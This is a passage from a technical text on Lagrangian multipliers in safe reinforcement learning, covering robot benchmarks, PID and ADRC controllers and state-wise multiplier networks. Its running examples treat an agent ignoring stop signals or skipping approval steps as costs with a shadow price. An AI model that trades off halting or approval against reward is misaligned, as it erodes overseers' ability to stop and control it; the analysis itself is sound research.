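The conditional limit doesn't add data. From the ten or so signals in 10,000 ordinary episodes, an operator can estimate the fraction that the agent ignores with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. If half of the episodes contain signals, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. This estimate needs no reweighting, because the fraction doesn't depend on how often signals arrive, as long as the agent responds to each one in the same way.

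The rewards still need the weights, because without them training optimises the agent for a world in which a stop signal interrupts every other episode. The agent might then avoid long tasks altogether. It would lose less reward by halting, so its measured shadow price would be below 50.

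## Robot benchmarks and the stability of trained multipliers

Researchers cannot compute the restricted optimum for a simulated walking robot exactly, so they train many agents at different penalties or limits and plot each agent's return against its cost. The slope of that plot estimates the shadow price, but it also depends on how well each agent learned.

### Frontiers from 2,000 training runs

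Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drew such plots for eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. (The figures here come from the March 2026 revision.) In the four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a small robot earns reward for actions such as reaching a goal and incurs cost for touching hazards. In the four velocity tasks, the legged robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant earn reward for moving forward fast and incur cost for exceeding a speed threshold.

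For each task they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per multiplier and 35 million steps per run. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restricts how far each update can change the policy. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. They used another 480 runs to compare three ways of setting the multiplier at two limits per task, for 2,480 runs in total.

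The frontiers have different shapes. Circle's is steep up to a cost of about 20 and fairly flat beyond it. Button's has nearly the same slope throughout. Hopper's is steep below a cost of 25, flatter from 25 to about 300, and then steep again. A price measured at one limit may therefore be a poor guide to the price at another limit on the same task. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing algorithms at several limits, such as 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper.

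They also find steeper slopes on the velocity tasks than on the navigation tasks, and conclude that the velocity limits are more restrictive. That doesn't follow, because slopes depend on the units of return and cost, and they attribute the difference to the scales of those two quantities.

### Where the frontiers depart from theory

An exact $V(d)$ is concave, so it can't steepen a second time as Hopper's curve does. Mixing a low-cost policy with a high-cost one would earn more reward at the costs in between than the curve shows.

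As a rough check, the table compares a fixed multiplier chosen from the frontier, dual ascent, and PID control, which adds damping terms to the multiplier's update. It shows the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds for each method.

| Task and limit | Fixed: return, cost | Dual ascent: return, cost | PID: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 ± 2.8, 8.5 ± 4.8 | 6.6 ± 3.1, 9.1 ± 2.5 | 22.3 ± 1.6, 27.5 ± 2.1 |
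| Goal, 25 | 23.8 ± 0.9, 25.5 ± 1.8 | 22.8 ± 1.9, 25.5 ± 0.6 | 24.7 ± 0.7, 30.8 ± 2.0 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 ± 604, 6.3 ± 6.3 | 1,683 ± 38, 24.5 ± 6.2 | 1,444 ± 510, 26.6 ± 15.7 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 ± 623, 429 ± 199 | 1,683 ± 141, 358 ± 35 | 1,713 ± 160, 347 ± 45 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 ± 6,697, 0.5 ± 1.0 | 3,387 ± 23, 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332 ± 73, 18.6 ± 7.6 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 ± 982, 506 ± 296 | 2,727 ± 1,055, 323 ± 163 | 2,204 ± 4,392, 377 ± 132 |

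On Hopper, dual ascent earned the same return at a limit of 400 as at 25, although its cost was almost 15 times as high. Suppose an operator runs the fixed-multiplier agents from the 400 row in 82% of episodes and the dual-ascent agents from the 25 row in the rest. The average cost is again 358, but the average return is about 1,927 instead of 1,683. (With only ten seeds the difference is about one and a half standard errors, so these rows alone don't settle the matter.)

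The Ant results depart further from theory. Relaxing a limit can't reduce the optimal reward, yet agents trained with dual ascent earned 660 less reward at a limit of 400 than at 25, and those trained with PID control earned 1,128 less. The agents trained at the looser limit learned worse policies.

Part of the spread across seeds has a different cause, which longer training wouldn't remove. A fixed multiplier can't hold an agent at an intermediate cost where $V(d)$ is nearly straight. At the looser limit, fixed multipliers gave a wider spread of costs than either adaptive method on all four velocity tasks. On HalfCheetah the standard deviation was 428 around a mean of 284, probably because some seeds ended near zero and others near 1,000.

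The frontier also changes with the algorithm. In a preliminary test on Circle, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience, and obtained a frontier with a different shape and a worse trade-off. The exact $V(d)$ depends only on the task, so at least one of these frontiers falls short of it.

### What rescaling does to the multiplier

The frontiers have slopes in return per unit of cost, but the multipliers behind them have different units. Spoor and colleagues use a rescaled update that Stooke and colleagues devised so that controller settings would carry over between tasks with differently scaled rewards and costs. It moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

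$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Big(\nabla_\theta J_R-\lambda\beta\,\nabla_\theta J_C\Big),\qquad \beta=\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_\theta J_C\rVert}.$$

The agent's penalty per unit of cost is $\lambda\beta$, where $\beta$ is the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 200 if the reward gradient is 200 times as long as the cost gradient, and 0.5 if it is half as long.

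At a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier chosen from the frontier was 4.33 for Button and 1.11 for Hopper. These numbers don't show that Button's restriction has the higher shadow price, because Hopper's returns are in the thousands and Button's are below 40. Since $\beta$ also varies with the policy, comparing multipliers within one task is unsafe too. Hopper's multiplier fell from 1.11 at a limit of 25 to 0.07 at 400, but the charge may have fallen by more or less than that factor of 16. (The 0.07 also lies below the range of the 25 multipliers tested.)

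In an exact version of this update, $\lambda$ would contain no information about the shadow price. Suppose training converges to a policy where $\nabla J_R=\lambda\beta\,\nabla J_C$ and neither gradient is zero. By the definition of $\beta$, $\nabla J_R$ and $\beta\,\nabla J_C$ have the same length, so $\lambda$ must be 1 whatever the restriction. If $\lambda$ were fixed below 1, every small step would raise the reward until the agent reached an unrestricted optimum, and if it were fixed above 1, every small step would lower the cost until it could fall no further.

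The real runs do reach intermediate costs, probably because sampling noise in both gradient estimates keeps their measured lengths away from zero. If such a run has settled, the average of $\lambda\beta$ near the end is the charge that balances the two gradients and a reasonable estimate of the local price. An experimenter has to record $\beta$ throughout training to calculate it.

### Why trained multipliers oscillate

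Dual ascent raises the multiplier while the cost exceeds the limit, so the multiplier peaks just as the cost falls to the limit. The multiplier is then too high, and the cost keeps falling. The multiplier now falls too, but by the time it is low enough for the cost to stop falling, the agent is well below its limit, and the same overshoot happens in the other direction.

The approval example from the section on theorems shows this in its simplest form. At a limit of 4, the shadow price is 4, and it stays at 4 for any limit between 0 and 10. Let $x$ be the agent's cost, and suppose it rises at a rate equal to the price minus the current charge:

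$$\dot x=4-\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha\,(x-4)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ddot x=-\alpha\,(x-4).$$

This is the equation of a frictionless spring. With $\alpha=0.25$, a starting cost of 7 and a multiplier that starts at the correct value of 4, the cost swings between 1 and 7 forever and the multiplier between 2.5 and 5.5. The multiplier's final value depends on when the operator stops the run, but its average over a complete cycle is exactly 4.

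In Stooke and colleagues' general version of these equations, the damping equals the curvature of the objective plus $\lambda$ times the curvature of the constraint. Here both are linear, so their curvatures are zero and there is no damping. The shadow price can therefore be hard to learn on the straight sections of $V(d)$, where it is constant.

Real training adds delay because the algorithm estimates costs from recent episodes and each round of training improves the policy only partly. Stooke and colleagues point out that the multiplier can drift away from the optimal value even if it starts there. Convergence proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, but an agent trained this way may break its limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

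Solving for the multiplier exactly at every update would be worse. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers a fixed policy with cost $c$, a limit $d$ and a multiplier capped at $\lambda_{\max}$. The only part of the Lagrangian that depends on the multiplier is $\lambda(d-c)$, which is linear in $\lambda$. Its minimum is at $\lambda=0$ if the cost is below the limit and at $\lambda_{\max}$ if the cost is above it. If the cost equals the limit, every multiplier is a minimum. The exact solution therefore jumps between the two extremes whenever the policy crosses its limit, even with perfect cost estimates. An intermediate value such as 4 depends on how policies respond to different multipliers, which can't be determined from one policy's cost.

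### Damping the oscillation with PID control

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that set the multiplier. The integral term is the accumulated overshoot, as in dual ascent. Stooke and colleagues added a term proportional to the current overshoot and another that depends on how fast the cost is changing. In the spring example, a proportional term of $k(x-4)$ changes the equation to

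$$\ddot x=-\alpha\,(x-4)-k\,\dot x .$$

The new term adds damping. With $k=1$ and $\alpha=0.25$, the cost settles at 4 without oscillating, and the multiplier also settles at 4.

Once the cost is constant and equal to the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are zero and the integral term equals the shadow price, so PID control does not change the value at which the multiplier settles. Before that, the multiplier also includes temporary corrections. At a cost of 7, for example, the proportional term alone adds 3, which is the proportional gain multiplied by the error and is not part of the shadow price.

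A multiplier may also look smooth because it changes slowly. Spoor and colleagues tested PID control on Goal with a limit of 10, and it ended with an average cost of 27.5. They used an integral gain of 0.0001, so an overshoot of 17.5 raises the multiplier by 0.00175 per update, or 1 unit in about 570 updates. Each run had 1,750 updates, one per batch of 20,000 steps. The multiplier started at 1 and was probably still rising when training ended, since the fixed multiplier they chose for this limit was 4.67. They acknowledge that they tested only one setting of the PID gains.

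A multiplier can settle even when the policy is poor. Yu and colleagues compared methods on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act from first-person images. On the easiest level of a task called Armament Burden, the PID agents had an average reward of 9.0 and an average cost of 49.8, just under the limit of 50, as expected from a working controller. Agents trained with Yu and colleagues' own method had a reward of 19.5 and a cost of 12.8, so the PID agents got less than half the reward possible within the limit. The multiplier that held their cost at 49.8, whatever its value, was balancing reward against cost around an inferior policy.

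Value gaps estimated from trained agents suffer from the same trouble. The unrestricted PPO agents on this task earned 9.7, so subtracting the best restricted result gives a value gap of −9.8, although the true gap can't be negative. (The comparison agents came from the benchmark's archive, with three runs each, so differences in training may account for some of this.)

### Estimating the disturbance

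Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID gains need retuning for every task. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering technique that treats everything unknown about a system as a single disturbance, estimates it from recent measurements, and adjusts the control to cancel it.

The method makes two changes to PID control. First, it replaces the limit with a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. For example, with a limit of 25, a tightening speed of 0.1 and a cost that starts at 60 and isn't yet changing, the target is still 51 after 10 time units and reaches 26.4 after 50. Second, it adds a term that estimates the disturbance from changes in cost. The strength of this estimate depends on an observer gain $\omega$, which the algorithm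 recalculates during training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on several robots with a cost limit of 25. On a task in which a simulated racing car had to reach goals, PPO with dual ascent exceeded the limit in 81% of training, PID control in 72% and ADRC in 47%. Their average costs over training were 54, 49 and 30. With TRPO, a related algorithm that also restricts the size of policy updates, the rates were 64%, 49% and 34%.

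Once the moving target has reached the limit and the cost has stopped changing, only the accumulated overshoot remains in the multiplier. An ADRC multiplier that has settled can therefore be a shadow price in the same way as a PID multiplier. Early in training, it enforces the looser moving target, so even a perfectly adapted multiplier would give the shadow price for a cost limit of, for example, 51 when the operator wants the price for a limit of 25.

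The changing observer gain $\omega$ also makes the multiplier harder to interpret. In the published algorithm, the integral part of the multiplier is $\omega$ times another gain times the accumulated overshoot. If $\omega$ doubles between two updates, so does this part of the multiplier, even if the agent's reward and cost haven't changed. An operator could mistake that jump for a rise in the shadow price.

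The results also depend strongly on the controller's settings. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the gain on the tracking error from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, the average cost over training on the racing-car task fell from 39.9 to 21.2 to 15.4. An optimal multiplier doesn't depend on this gain, so differences this large mean that training was away from the optimum much of the time. The headline claims of 74% fewer violations, 89% smaller violations and 67% lower average cost match a comparison of the 0.01 setting with PID control.

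Lower average cost is good for an operator who wants to avoid violations during training, but it can be a problem for measuring a shadow price. On a swimming robot, the final PPO agents trained with ADRC had an average cost of 16.8, compared with 22.4 for PID control, and earned about the same reward. An optimal multiplier has to be zero when the agent's average cost is below the limit. If the ADRC multiplier was still positive at 16.8, it could at best have been the price of a limit of 16.8.

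Zhang and colleagues also state that, in a simplified model where the multiplier directly changes the acceleration of the cost, the cost converges to any limit if the observer gain is large enough. They say explicitly in their appendix that the model is a local abstraction. The result can't hold for real costs, since no agent can meet a negative limit when costs are never negative. The model also omits the reward, so convergence in it is no evidence that the multiplier equals a marginal reward.

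### A multiplier that responds before the limit

Yu and colleagues take a different route with Structural Dual Adaptation. Instead of accumulating overshoots, they compute a new multiplier from each batch of episodes by minimising

$$\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{(R-\lambda C)/\tau}\big]+\lambda\,(d-c)+\frac{\lambda^2}{2b},$$

where $R$ and $C$ are one episode's total reward and cost, $c$ is the average cost, and $\tau$ and $b$ are settings. The last term makes the response continuous. Between zero and the cap, the solution satisfies

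$$\lambda=b\,\big(c+m(\lambda)-d\big),$$

where $m(\lambda)$ is another average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return.

If every episode has the same cost, $m$ equals $c$ and the multiplier is $b(2c-d)$. With a limit of $d=25$ and their setting of $b=0.1$, the multiplier is zero up to a cost of 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at a cost of 25, so the agent is penalized long before it exceeds the limit.

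This multiplier can settle while the agent's cost is above or below the limit, which is 25 here. Suppose the shadow price is 1 at every limit in the relevant range. The agent settles at a cost of 17.5, where the charge is also 1, and leaves 7.5 units of its allowance unused. If the price is 4, it settles at 32.5 and breaks the limit. In both cases the multiplier correctly gives the price at the agent's actual cost, but if the price varies with the limit, that is the wrong price for a limit of 25.

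Yu and colleagues prove that the resting multiplier equals the optimal one if $b$ has the right value, under conditions that include a small enough $b$ for training to converge. The right value is the optimal multiplier divided by $m$, so it is 0.04 in the example with a price of 1 and 0.16 in the example with a price of 4. An operator has to know the shadow price in order to choose the setting that would reveal it. (Their theorem also adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward, so its multiplier prices reward and bonus together.)

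The limitation is clearer when the units change. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 100, a shadow price of 1 becomes 100. An uncapped dual-ascent multiplier would eventually reach that value. Yu and colleagues cap their multiplier at 10, and with $b=0.1$ it reaches 10 only when $c+m$ exceeds the limit by 100.

The method was the only one tested whose average cost stayed within the limit in all 18 HASARD settings. The table compares it with dual ascent on two velocity tasks, both using PPO with a limit of 25.

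| Task and method | Average change in multiplier per update | Updates above the limit | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, dual ascent | 0.0075 | 38.7% | 3.25 |
| Ant, Structural Dual Adaptation | 0.0865 | 6.7% | 0.18 |
| Walker2d, dual ascent | 0.0115 | 41.7% | 4.90 |
| Walker2d, Structural Dual Adaptation | 0.1154 | 13.0% | 1.41 |

The agents broke their limits much less often, but their multipliers moved at least ten times as much per update. Keeping the cost steady is a separate goal from keeping the multiplier steady, and here the controller steadied the cost by letting the multiplier vary more.

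Results on Ant barely depended on how much the multiplier moved. When Yu and colleagues raised $b$ from 0.1 to infinity, the multiplier's average change per update rose from 0.09 to 0.80, but the final reward fell only from 3,200 to 3,086, and all the final costs were between 10 and 20. Very different multiplier paths can produce agents that perform similarly, so good performance is weak evidence that the multiplier is a good price estimate.

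### Underestimated costs in off-policy training

PPO and TRPO learn from the current policy's episodes. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC also reuse experience from earlier policies, so they depend on a critic, a network that predicts the long-run consequences of an action. If the critic underestimates costs, the multiplier is wrong even after training settles.

SAC's design makes it likely that the cost will be underestimated. SAC trains two critics for the reward and uses the lower prediction, because the agent tends to choose actions whose value a critic overestimates. Yu and colleagues' version also uses the lower of two cost predictions, which makes actions look safer than they are. If the two predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower one is too low by $0.56\sigma$ on average. Each prediction feeds into the next training target,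 so at a discount factor of 0.99 the bias could build up to about $56\sigma$.

An error in the critic changes the agent's choices if it shrinks the differences between actions, but not if it is the same for every action. The effect of this shrinking on the multiplier depends on where the algorithm uses the critic. One such error would be a critic that predicts only 60% of every cost in the approval example with a limit of 8, where the shadow price is 4.

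If dual ascent uses measured costs and only the agent uses the critic, the multiplier rises until 60% of it equals 4, so it settles at 6.7. The agent behaves correctly, but the multiplier is 67% too high. If dual ascent also uses the critic, it stops when the predicted cost is 8, which is a true cost of 13.3. The price there is only 1, so the multiplier settles at $1/0.6$, or 1.7, which is far below the correct value of 4.

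In tests by Yu and colleagues with a cost limit of 25, SAC with dual ascent ended above the limit on three of five velocity tasks, with average costs of 42 on Ant, 44 on HalfCheetah and 31 on Walker2d. PPO with dual ascent exceeded it only on Swimmer, at 28. Critics that underestimate costs would produce this pattern, but so would a multiplier that adjusts too slowly. Replacing dual ascent with Structural Dual Adaptation brought SAC's average cost below 25 on all five tasks, so biased critics can't be the whole explanation.

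The results of Zhang and colleagues are similarly mixed. Replacing dual ascent with ADRC reduced the violation rate of TD3, another off-policy algorithm, only from 75% to 71% on the racing-car task, but from 81% to 41% on a task where a car had to push an object.

An operator can check for the bias by running the final policy in fresh episodes and comparing the discounted costs with the critic's predictions. The comparison should include a few deliberately different actions from the same states, because the agent responds to predicted differences between actions.

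### Estimating a price from training runs

A multiplier from a single run could be wrong because of rescaling, oscillation, slow adaptation, a poor policy or a biased critic. Comparing returns at different constraint limits avoids most of these errors because it doesn't use the multiplier.

1. Choose at least three limits, with one on each side of the limit of interest, and train ten or more seeds at each. Keep the reward, the algorithm and the controller's gains the same.
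2. Run every final policy in fresh episodes and measure its return and cost. Keep the seeds that broke the limit, because dropping them biases the comparison.
3. Check that longer training doesn't change the results. If a looser limit gives a lower return, or the slope rises as the limit loosens, the agents at some of the limits have learned poor policies.
4. Divide the difference in average return by the difference in average measured cost, separately for the tighter and the looser side. At a kink, the two slopes estimate the ends of the price interval.
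5. Resample the seeds many times and recalculate the slopes to get a confidence interval for each.
6. Compare the slopes with the multiplier, averaged over several complete oscillations and converted to reward per unit of cost. If the multiplier lies far outside the interval, don't use it as a price.

Spoor and colleagues published results for only two limits per task, which is enough for a crude version of the fourth step. The table gives the gain in return per extra unit of measured cost between the tighter and the looser limit. The standard errors are based on the spread of returns across ten seeds and do not include the uncertainty in the costs.

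| Task | Limits | Fixed multiplier | Dual ascent | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 1.06 ± 0.05 | 0.98 ± 0.07 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1.63 ± 0.65 | 0.00 ± 0.14 | 0.84 ± 0.53 |
| Walker2d | 25 and 400 | 4.09 ± 0.92 | 0.76 ± 0.37 | 2.47 ± 0.50 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 and 400 | 4.40 ± 2.24 | 0.66 ± 0.82 | 1.08 ± 0.70 |
| Ant | 25 and 400 | 13.1 ± 4.2 | −2.2 ± 1.1 | −3.2 ± 3.9 |

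On Goal, the fixed multiplier and dual ascent both give a price of about 1, while PID control gives a lower price over a different range of costs, 27 to 31. On the velocity tasks, the prices differ by large factors across methods, partly because the fixed-multiplier agents ended well below the tighter limit, so their range includes the steepest part of the frontier. But on Walker2d, dual ascent and PID control gave prices of 0.76 and 2.47 over nearly the same range.

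More seeds would narrow the intervals, but small changes in a limit require many of them. The standard error of the slope is roughly $\sqrt{2/n}\,s/\Delta$ for $n$ seeds at each limit, a standard deviation $s$ in return and a difference $\Delta$ in cost. Hopper's standard deviation under dual ascent is 141, so a standard error of 0.1 requires about 36 seeds at each limit when the costs are 333 apart, but about 1,600 when they are 50 apart. At 23 processor-core hours per run, the narrower comparison would use more computing than Spoor and colleagues' entire study.

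Each average return is also only a lower bound on the best return achievable at that cost, so the difference between two of them can be too large or too small. The slope describes how much return the operator would gain by relaxing the limit and retraining with the same algorithm. An operator who plans to do this may find it more useful than the exact shadow price.

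## Experiments with a separate price for each state

Under a limit on average cost, an agent can exceed the limit from some starting states if it stays well below it from others. Several research groups instead require the limit to hold from every state and train a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state. Such a network could show an operator where a restriction reduces reward, as well as how much it reduces reward overall.

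### A limit for every starting state

Let $v_R^\pi(s)$ and $v_C^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted reward and cost when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. A state-wise constraint requires $v_C^\pi(s)\le d$ for every possible starting state, not just on average over the starting distribution $\beta$. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give each state its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$. With the signs used here, their Lagrangian is

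$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\beta}\Big[v_R^\pi(s)-\lambda(s)\,\big(v_C^\pi(s)-d\big)\Big].$$

At the optimum, $\lambda(s)$ is zero unless the agent reaches the limit in state $s$.

In the approval example from the section on theorems, deployments make up half of the assignments and gain 4 per unapproved step, while uploads make up a quarter and gain 1 per unapproved step. Under a state-wise limit of 4, the agent skips approval on a fifth of the steps in every deployment and every upload. The multipliers are 4 for deployments, 1 for uploads and 0 for reading. The agent earns 109, compared with 116 when the same limit applies to the average, because it can no longer use its whole allowance on deployments.

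Relaxing the limit by one unit for every assignment gains $0.5\times4+0.25\times1=2.25$. But a single multiplier of 2.25 would be a poor penalty, because the agent would skip approval on every step of a deployment, which breaks the limit, and would never skip it in an upload, which leaves the allowance unused.

Ma and colleagues also state a theorem that the best reward under state-wise limits is at least as high as under an average limit. This conflicts with another of their theorems, in which they show that any policy that meets the state-wise limits also meets the average one when every starting state is feasible. The best reward under state-wise limits therefore can't be higher. The error is in a lemma where they claim that minimising a convex function of two variables over one of them gives a concave function of the other, when it gives a convex one.

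### The first multiplier networks

An early experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk at 0.5 metres per second or faster while using as little power as possible. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained one network to predict reward and cost and to output the multiplier $\lambda(s)$. They assumed that similar states have similar multipliers, so the network could generalise to states it had not seen. With a single multiplier, the robot swung between walking too slowly and too fast. With state-dependent multipliers, it kept closer to the target speed and used slightly less power. It overshot the target by 0.05 metres per second with a power penalty of 143 watts, compared with 0.13 metres per second and at least 251 watts under the best fixed penalties.

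Ma and colleagues tested their network on two navigation tasks that allowed at most 10% of a robot's steps to be dangerous. The table compares the network with two methods that use a single multiplier, TRPO and PPO with dual ascent. The last column shows how many of 100 test episodes exceeded the 10% limit.

| Task and method | Return | Dangerous steps | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
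| Point-Button, multiplier network | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button, TRPO | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| Point-Button, PPO | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car-Goal, multiplier network | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal, TRPO | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Car-Goal, PPO | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

On Car-Goal, PPO met the limit on average but broke it in almost half of the test episodes. Agents trained with the multiplier network broke it far less often, but they were also more cautious overall, with about 6% dangerous steps, so some of the improvement might come from caution alone. A single multiplier with a limit of 6% would have been a useful comparison.

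### Training the network beside the policy

These algorithms train the critics, the policy and the multiplier network together. The multiplier network raises $\lambda(s)$ where the critics' estimate of the cost exceeds the limit. Yu, Ma and colleagues prove in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that such a scheme converges to a locally optimal policy if the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest of all. Each component then has time to adapt before the slower ones change much. The proof also requires a finite number of states and step sizes that shrink over time, with the ratio of each slower step size to the next faster one going to zero.

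The published settings don't always keep the multipliers learning more slowly than the policy. Ma and colleagues update the multipliers a third as often as the policy but with a higher initial learning rate ($5\times10^{-5}$ against $3\times10^{-5}$), so the multipliers start at a little over half the policy's speed. The learning rates then fall to $5\times10^{-6}$ for the multipliers and $10^{-6}$ for the policy, so the multipliers end up about 1.7 times as fast as the policy. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method still oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated.

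### States from which no policy can comply

A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, every policy leads to a collision. As with a hard prohibition, dual ascent then keeps raising the multiplier throughout training. With a step size of 0.01 and a constant overshoot of 3, the multiplier reaches 300 after 10,000 updates, even if braking does not reduce the agent's reward.

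Yu and colleagues stop this growth by capping the multipliers. They prove that the capped problem approaches the original one as the cap rises, if both have a unique solution. A very large multiplier is useful for control because it makes the agent ignore reward and choose the least dangerous action. But an operator who reads the multipliers as prices would conclude that the restriction reduces reward most in the states where no policy can satisfy it.

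Ma and colleagues use the multipliers to test feasibility. They interpret a multiplier of zero as a state safely inside the limit, a finite value as a state on the boundary, and an infinite value as an infeasible state. In their navigation tasks, they treat anything above 2 as infinite. In one episode, $\lambda(s)$ was above 2 while a robot waited for moving blocks to clear its path. The multiplier fell once the path was clear and was zero near the goal. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses the same kind of threshold for automated driving.

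The threshold of 2 came from dividing the average size of the reward gradient by the average size of the cost gradient. At an optimum, a feasible state where the limit binds has a multiplier roughly equal to that ratio. The test can therefore label a state infeasible when compliance there is possible but means giving up more reward than usual.

Measuring feasibility separately is safer. Yu and colleagues train a function that predicts the worst future violation from each state, and a state is feasible under the policy if this prediction is zero or below. On a two-dimensional problem with a known answer, the learned set of feasible states closely matched the exact one. Exact sets are rarely available for larger problems. According to Ganai, Gao and Herbert's *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the standard method of computing them has been practical only for systems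 with up to six dimensions.

The worst violation on a path is a weak training signal, because removing a smaller violation on the same path doesn't change it. Using it also requires assuming that the outcome of every action is certain. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint. Its algorithm uses this probability under the safest policy to decide how to weight reward against reducing violations in each state. An operator could use such an estimate to exclude infeasible states before interpreting any multipliers as prices.

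### The Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network

In a multiplier network, an error in one state also changes the multipliers of neighbouring states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. The network may generalise a high multiplier from a hazard to the safe area around it. When the policy stops visiting a hazard, the network may lose the high multiplier there while training on other states.

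When a network computes the multipliers, an update meant for one state can also change the multiplier at another. Suppose the network has a single weight $w$ and $\lambda(s)=w\,\phi(s)$, with $\phi=3$ at a hazard and $\phi=2$ at a safe state nearby. The multiplier should rise by 1 at the hazard and stay the same at the safe state. A gradient ascent step with step size 1 raises $w$ by 3, so the multiplier rises by 9 at the hazard and by 6 at the safe state.

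Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, replaces gradient ascent with supervised regression. It first computes a target for every sampled state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\},$$

where $F(s)$ is the predicted discounted cost and $\rho$ a penalty factor, and then trains the network to reduce its squared distance from the targets. In the one-weight example, the best fit raises the hazard's multiplier by 0.69 and the safe state's by 0.46. The regression corrects the size of the step, but some of the error still spreads, because both states share the same weight. A larger network can separate them better.

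Regression and gradient ascent are also similar. Where the target is positive, the first gradient step of the regression points in the same direction as dual ascent, and the two differ only in later steps. They differ from the first step only where the target is zero. ALaM takes five small steps per update.

The second change is a quadratic penalty on violations. The agent's price per unit of cost becomes $\max\{0,\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\}$, so it rises as soon as the predicted cost does, before the multiplier network adjusts. This resembles the proportional term in PID control, applied separately to each state. ALaM raises $\rho$ by 1% whenever the typical violation exceeds $1/\rho$, up to a maximum of 5. It also slows the multiplier network relative to the other networks much more than Ma and colleagues do. The multiplier network has a tenth of the others' learning rate and trains only once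 every 200 steps, which makes it about 400 times slower even with five gradient steps per update.

In the theory, the limit is zero and costs are never negative, so the target can never fall. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues allow a discounted cost of 0.1, so the target can fall, but slowly. With $\rho=5$, a predicted cost of 10 raises it by 49.5 in one update, while a predicted cost of zero lowers it by 0.5. At their discount factor of 0.99, the limit of 0.1 also permits a single certain violation 230 steps away.

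Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution of the dual problem. The proof assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy, which is generally false in reinforcement learning because averaging two policies usually doesn't average their rewards. It also assumes that an optimal set of multipliers exists, which is false if no policy can satisfy the constraint from some starting state. The proof guarantees only weak convergence, which means that the average multiplier over any fixed region of states converges, but the multiplier of an individual state may not.

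The ALaM experiments used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. Across the tasks, five robots had to obey speed limits, navigate around obstacles, press buttons or drive in a circle. The main comparison methods all used SAC and included dual ascent with a single multiplier, PID control, an earlier augmented Lagrangian method and the multiplier network of Ma and colleagues. Three further comparison methods did not use multipliers in this way.

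Zhang and colleagues rescaled the results on each task to a range from 0 to 1, and ALaM had the highest average return and the lowest average cost. Its training curves were visibly steadier than those of the older multiplier network. A version of ALaM that used gradient ascent instead of regression oscillated more and performed worse. Zhang and colleagues published these results as plots, and the rescaled averages don't show how much the methods differ in the original units of return or cost.

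Zhang and colleagues also mapped $\lambda(s)$ around the obstacles in a navigation task. As the robot's speed increased, ALaM's multipliers rose around the obstacles, where a faster robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside them, where a faster robot leaves sooner. The older network gave high values almost everywhere at high speed. They call ALaM's multipliers well calibrated, and the maps fit the physics of braking. But a robot inside an obstacle is already breaking the rule, so the multiplier there reflects how long the violation will last, not how much reward the robot would lose by complying. Zhang and colleagues did not compare any multiplier with the reward gained by relaxing the limit.

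### Turning many prices into one ranking

To rank whole restrictions, an operator has to reduce each function $\lambda(s)$ to one number. The average over the starting distribution has the clearest meaning, because it gives the gain from relaxing the limit slightly in every state at once. The maximum gives the shadow price in the worst state but ignores how often that state occurs.

The table covers both methods under the approval rule and the halting rule. In the halting case, a stop signal arrives in one episode in a thousand, and ignoring it gains 50. The halting limit applies to the probability of ignoring a signal once it has arrived. The last row is for a hypothetical case in which 1% of starting states are infeasible and the algorithm caps their multipliers at 1,000.

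| Restriction | Average multiplier | Highest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | 2.25 | 4 |
| Halting rule | 0.05 | 50 |
| Halting rule with infeasible states | about 10 | 1,000 |

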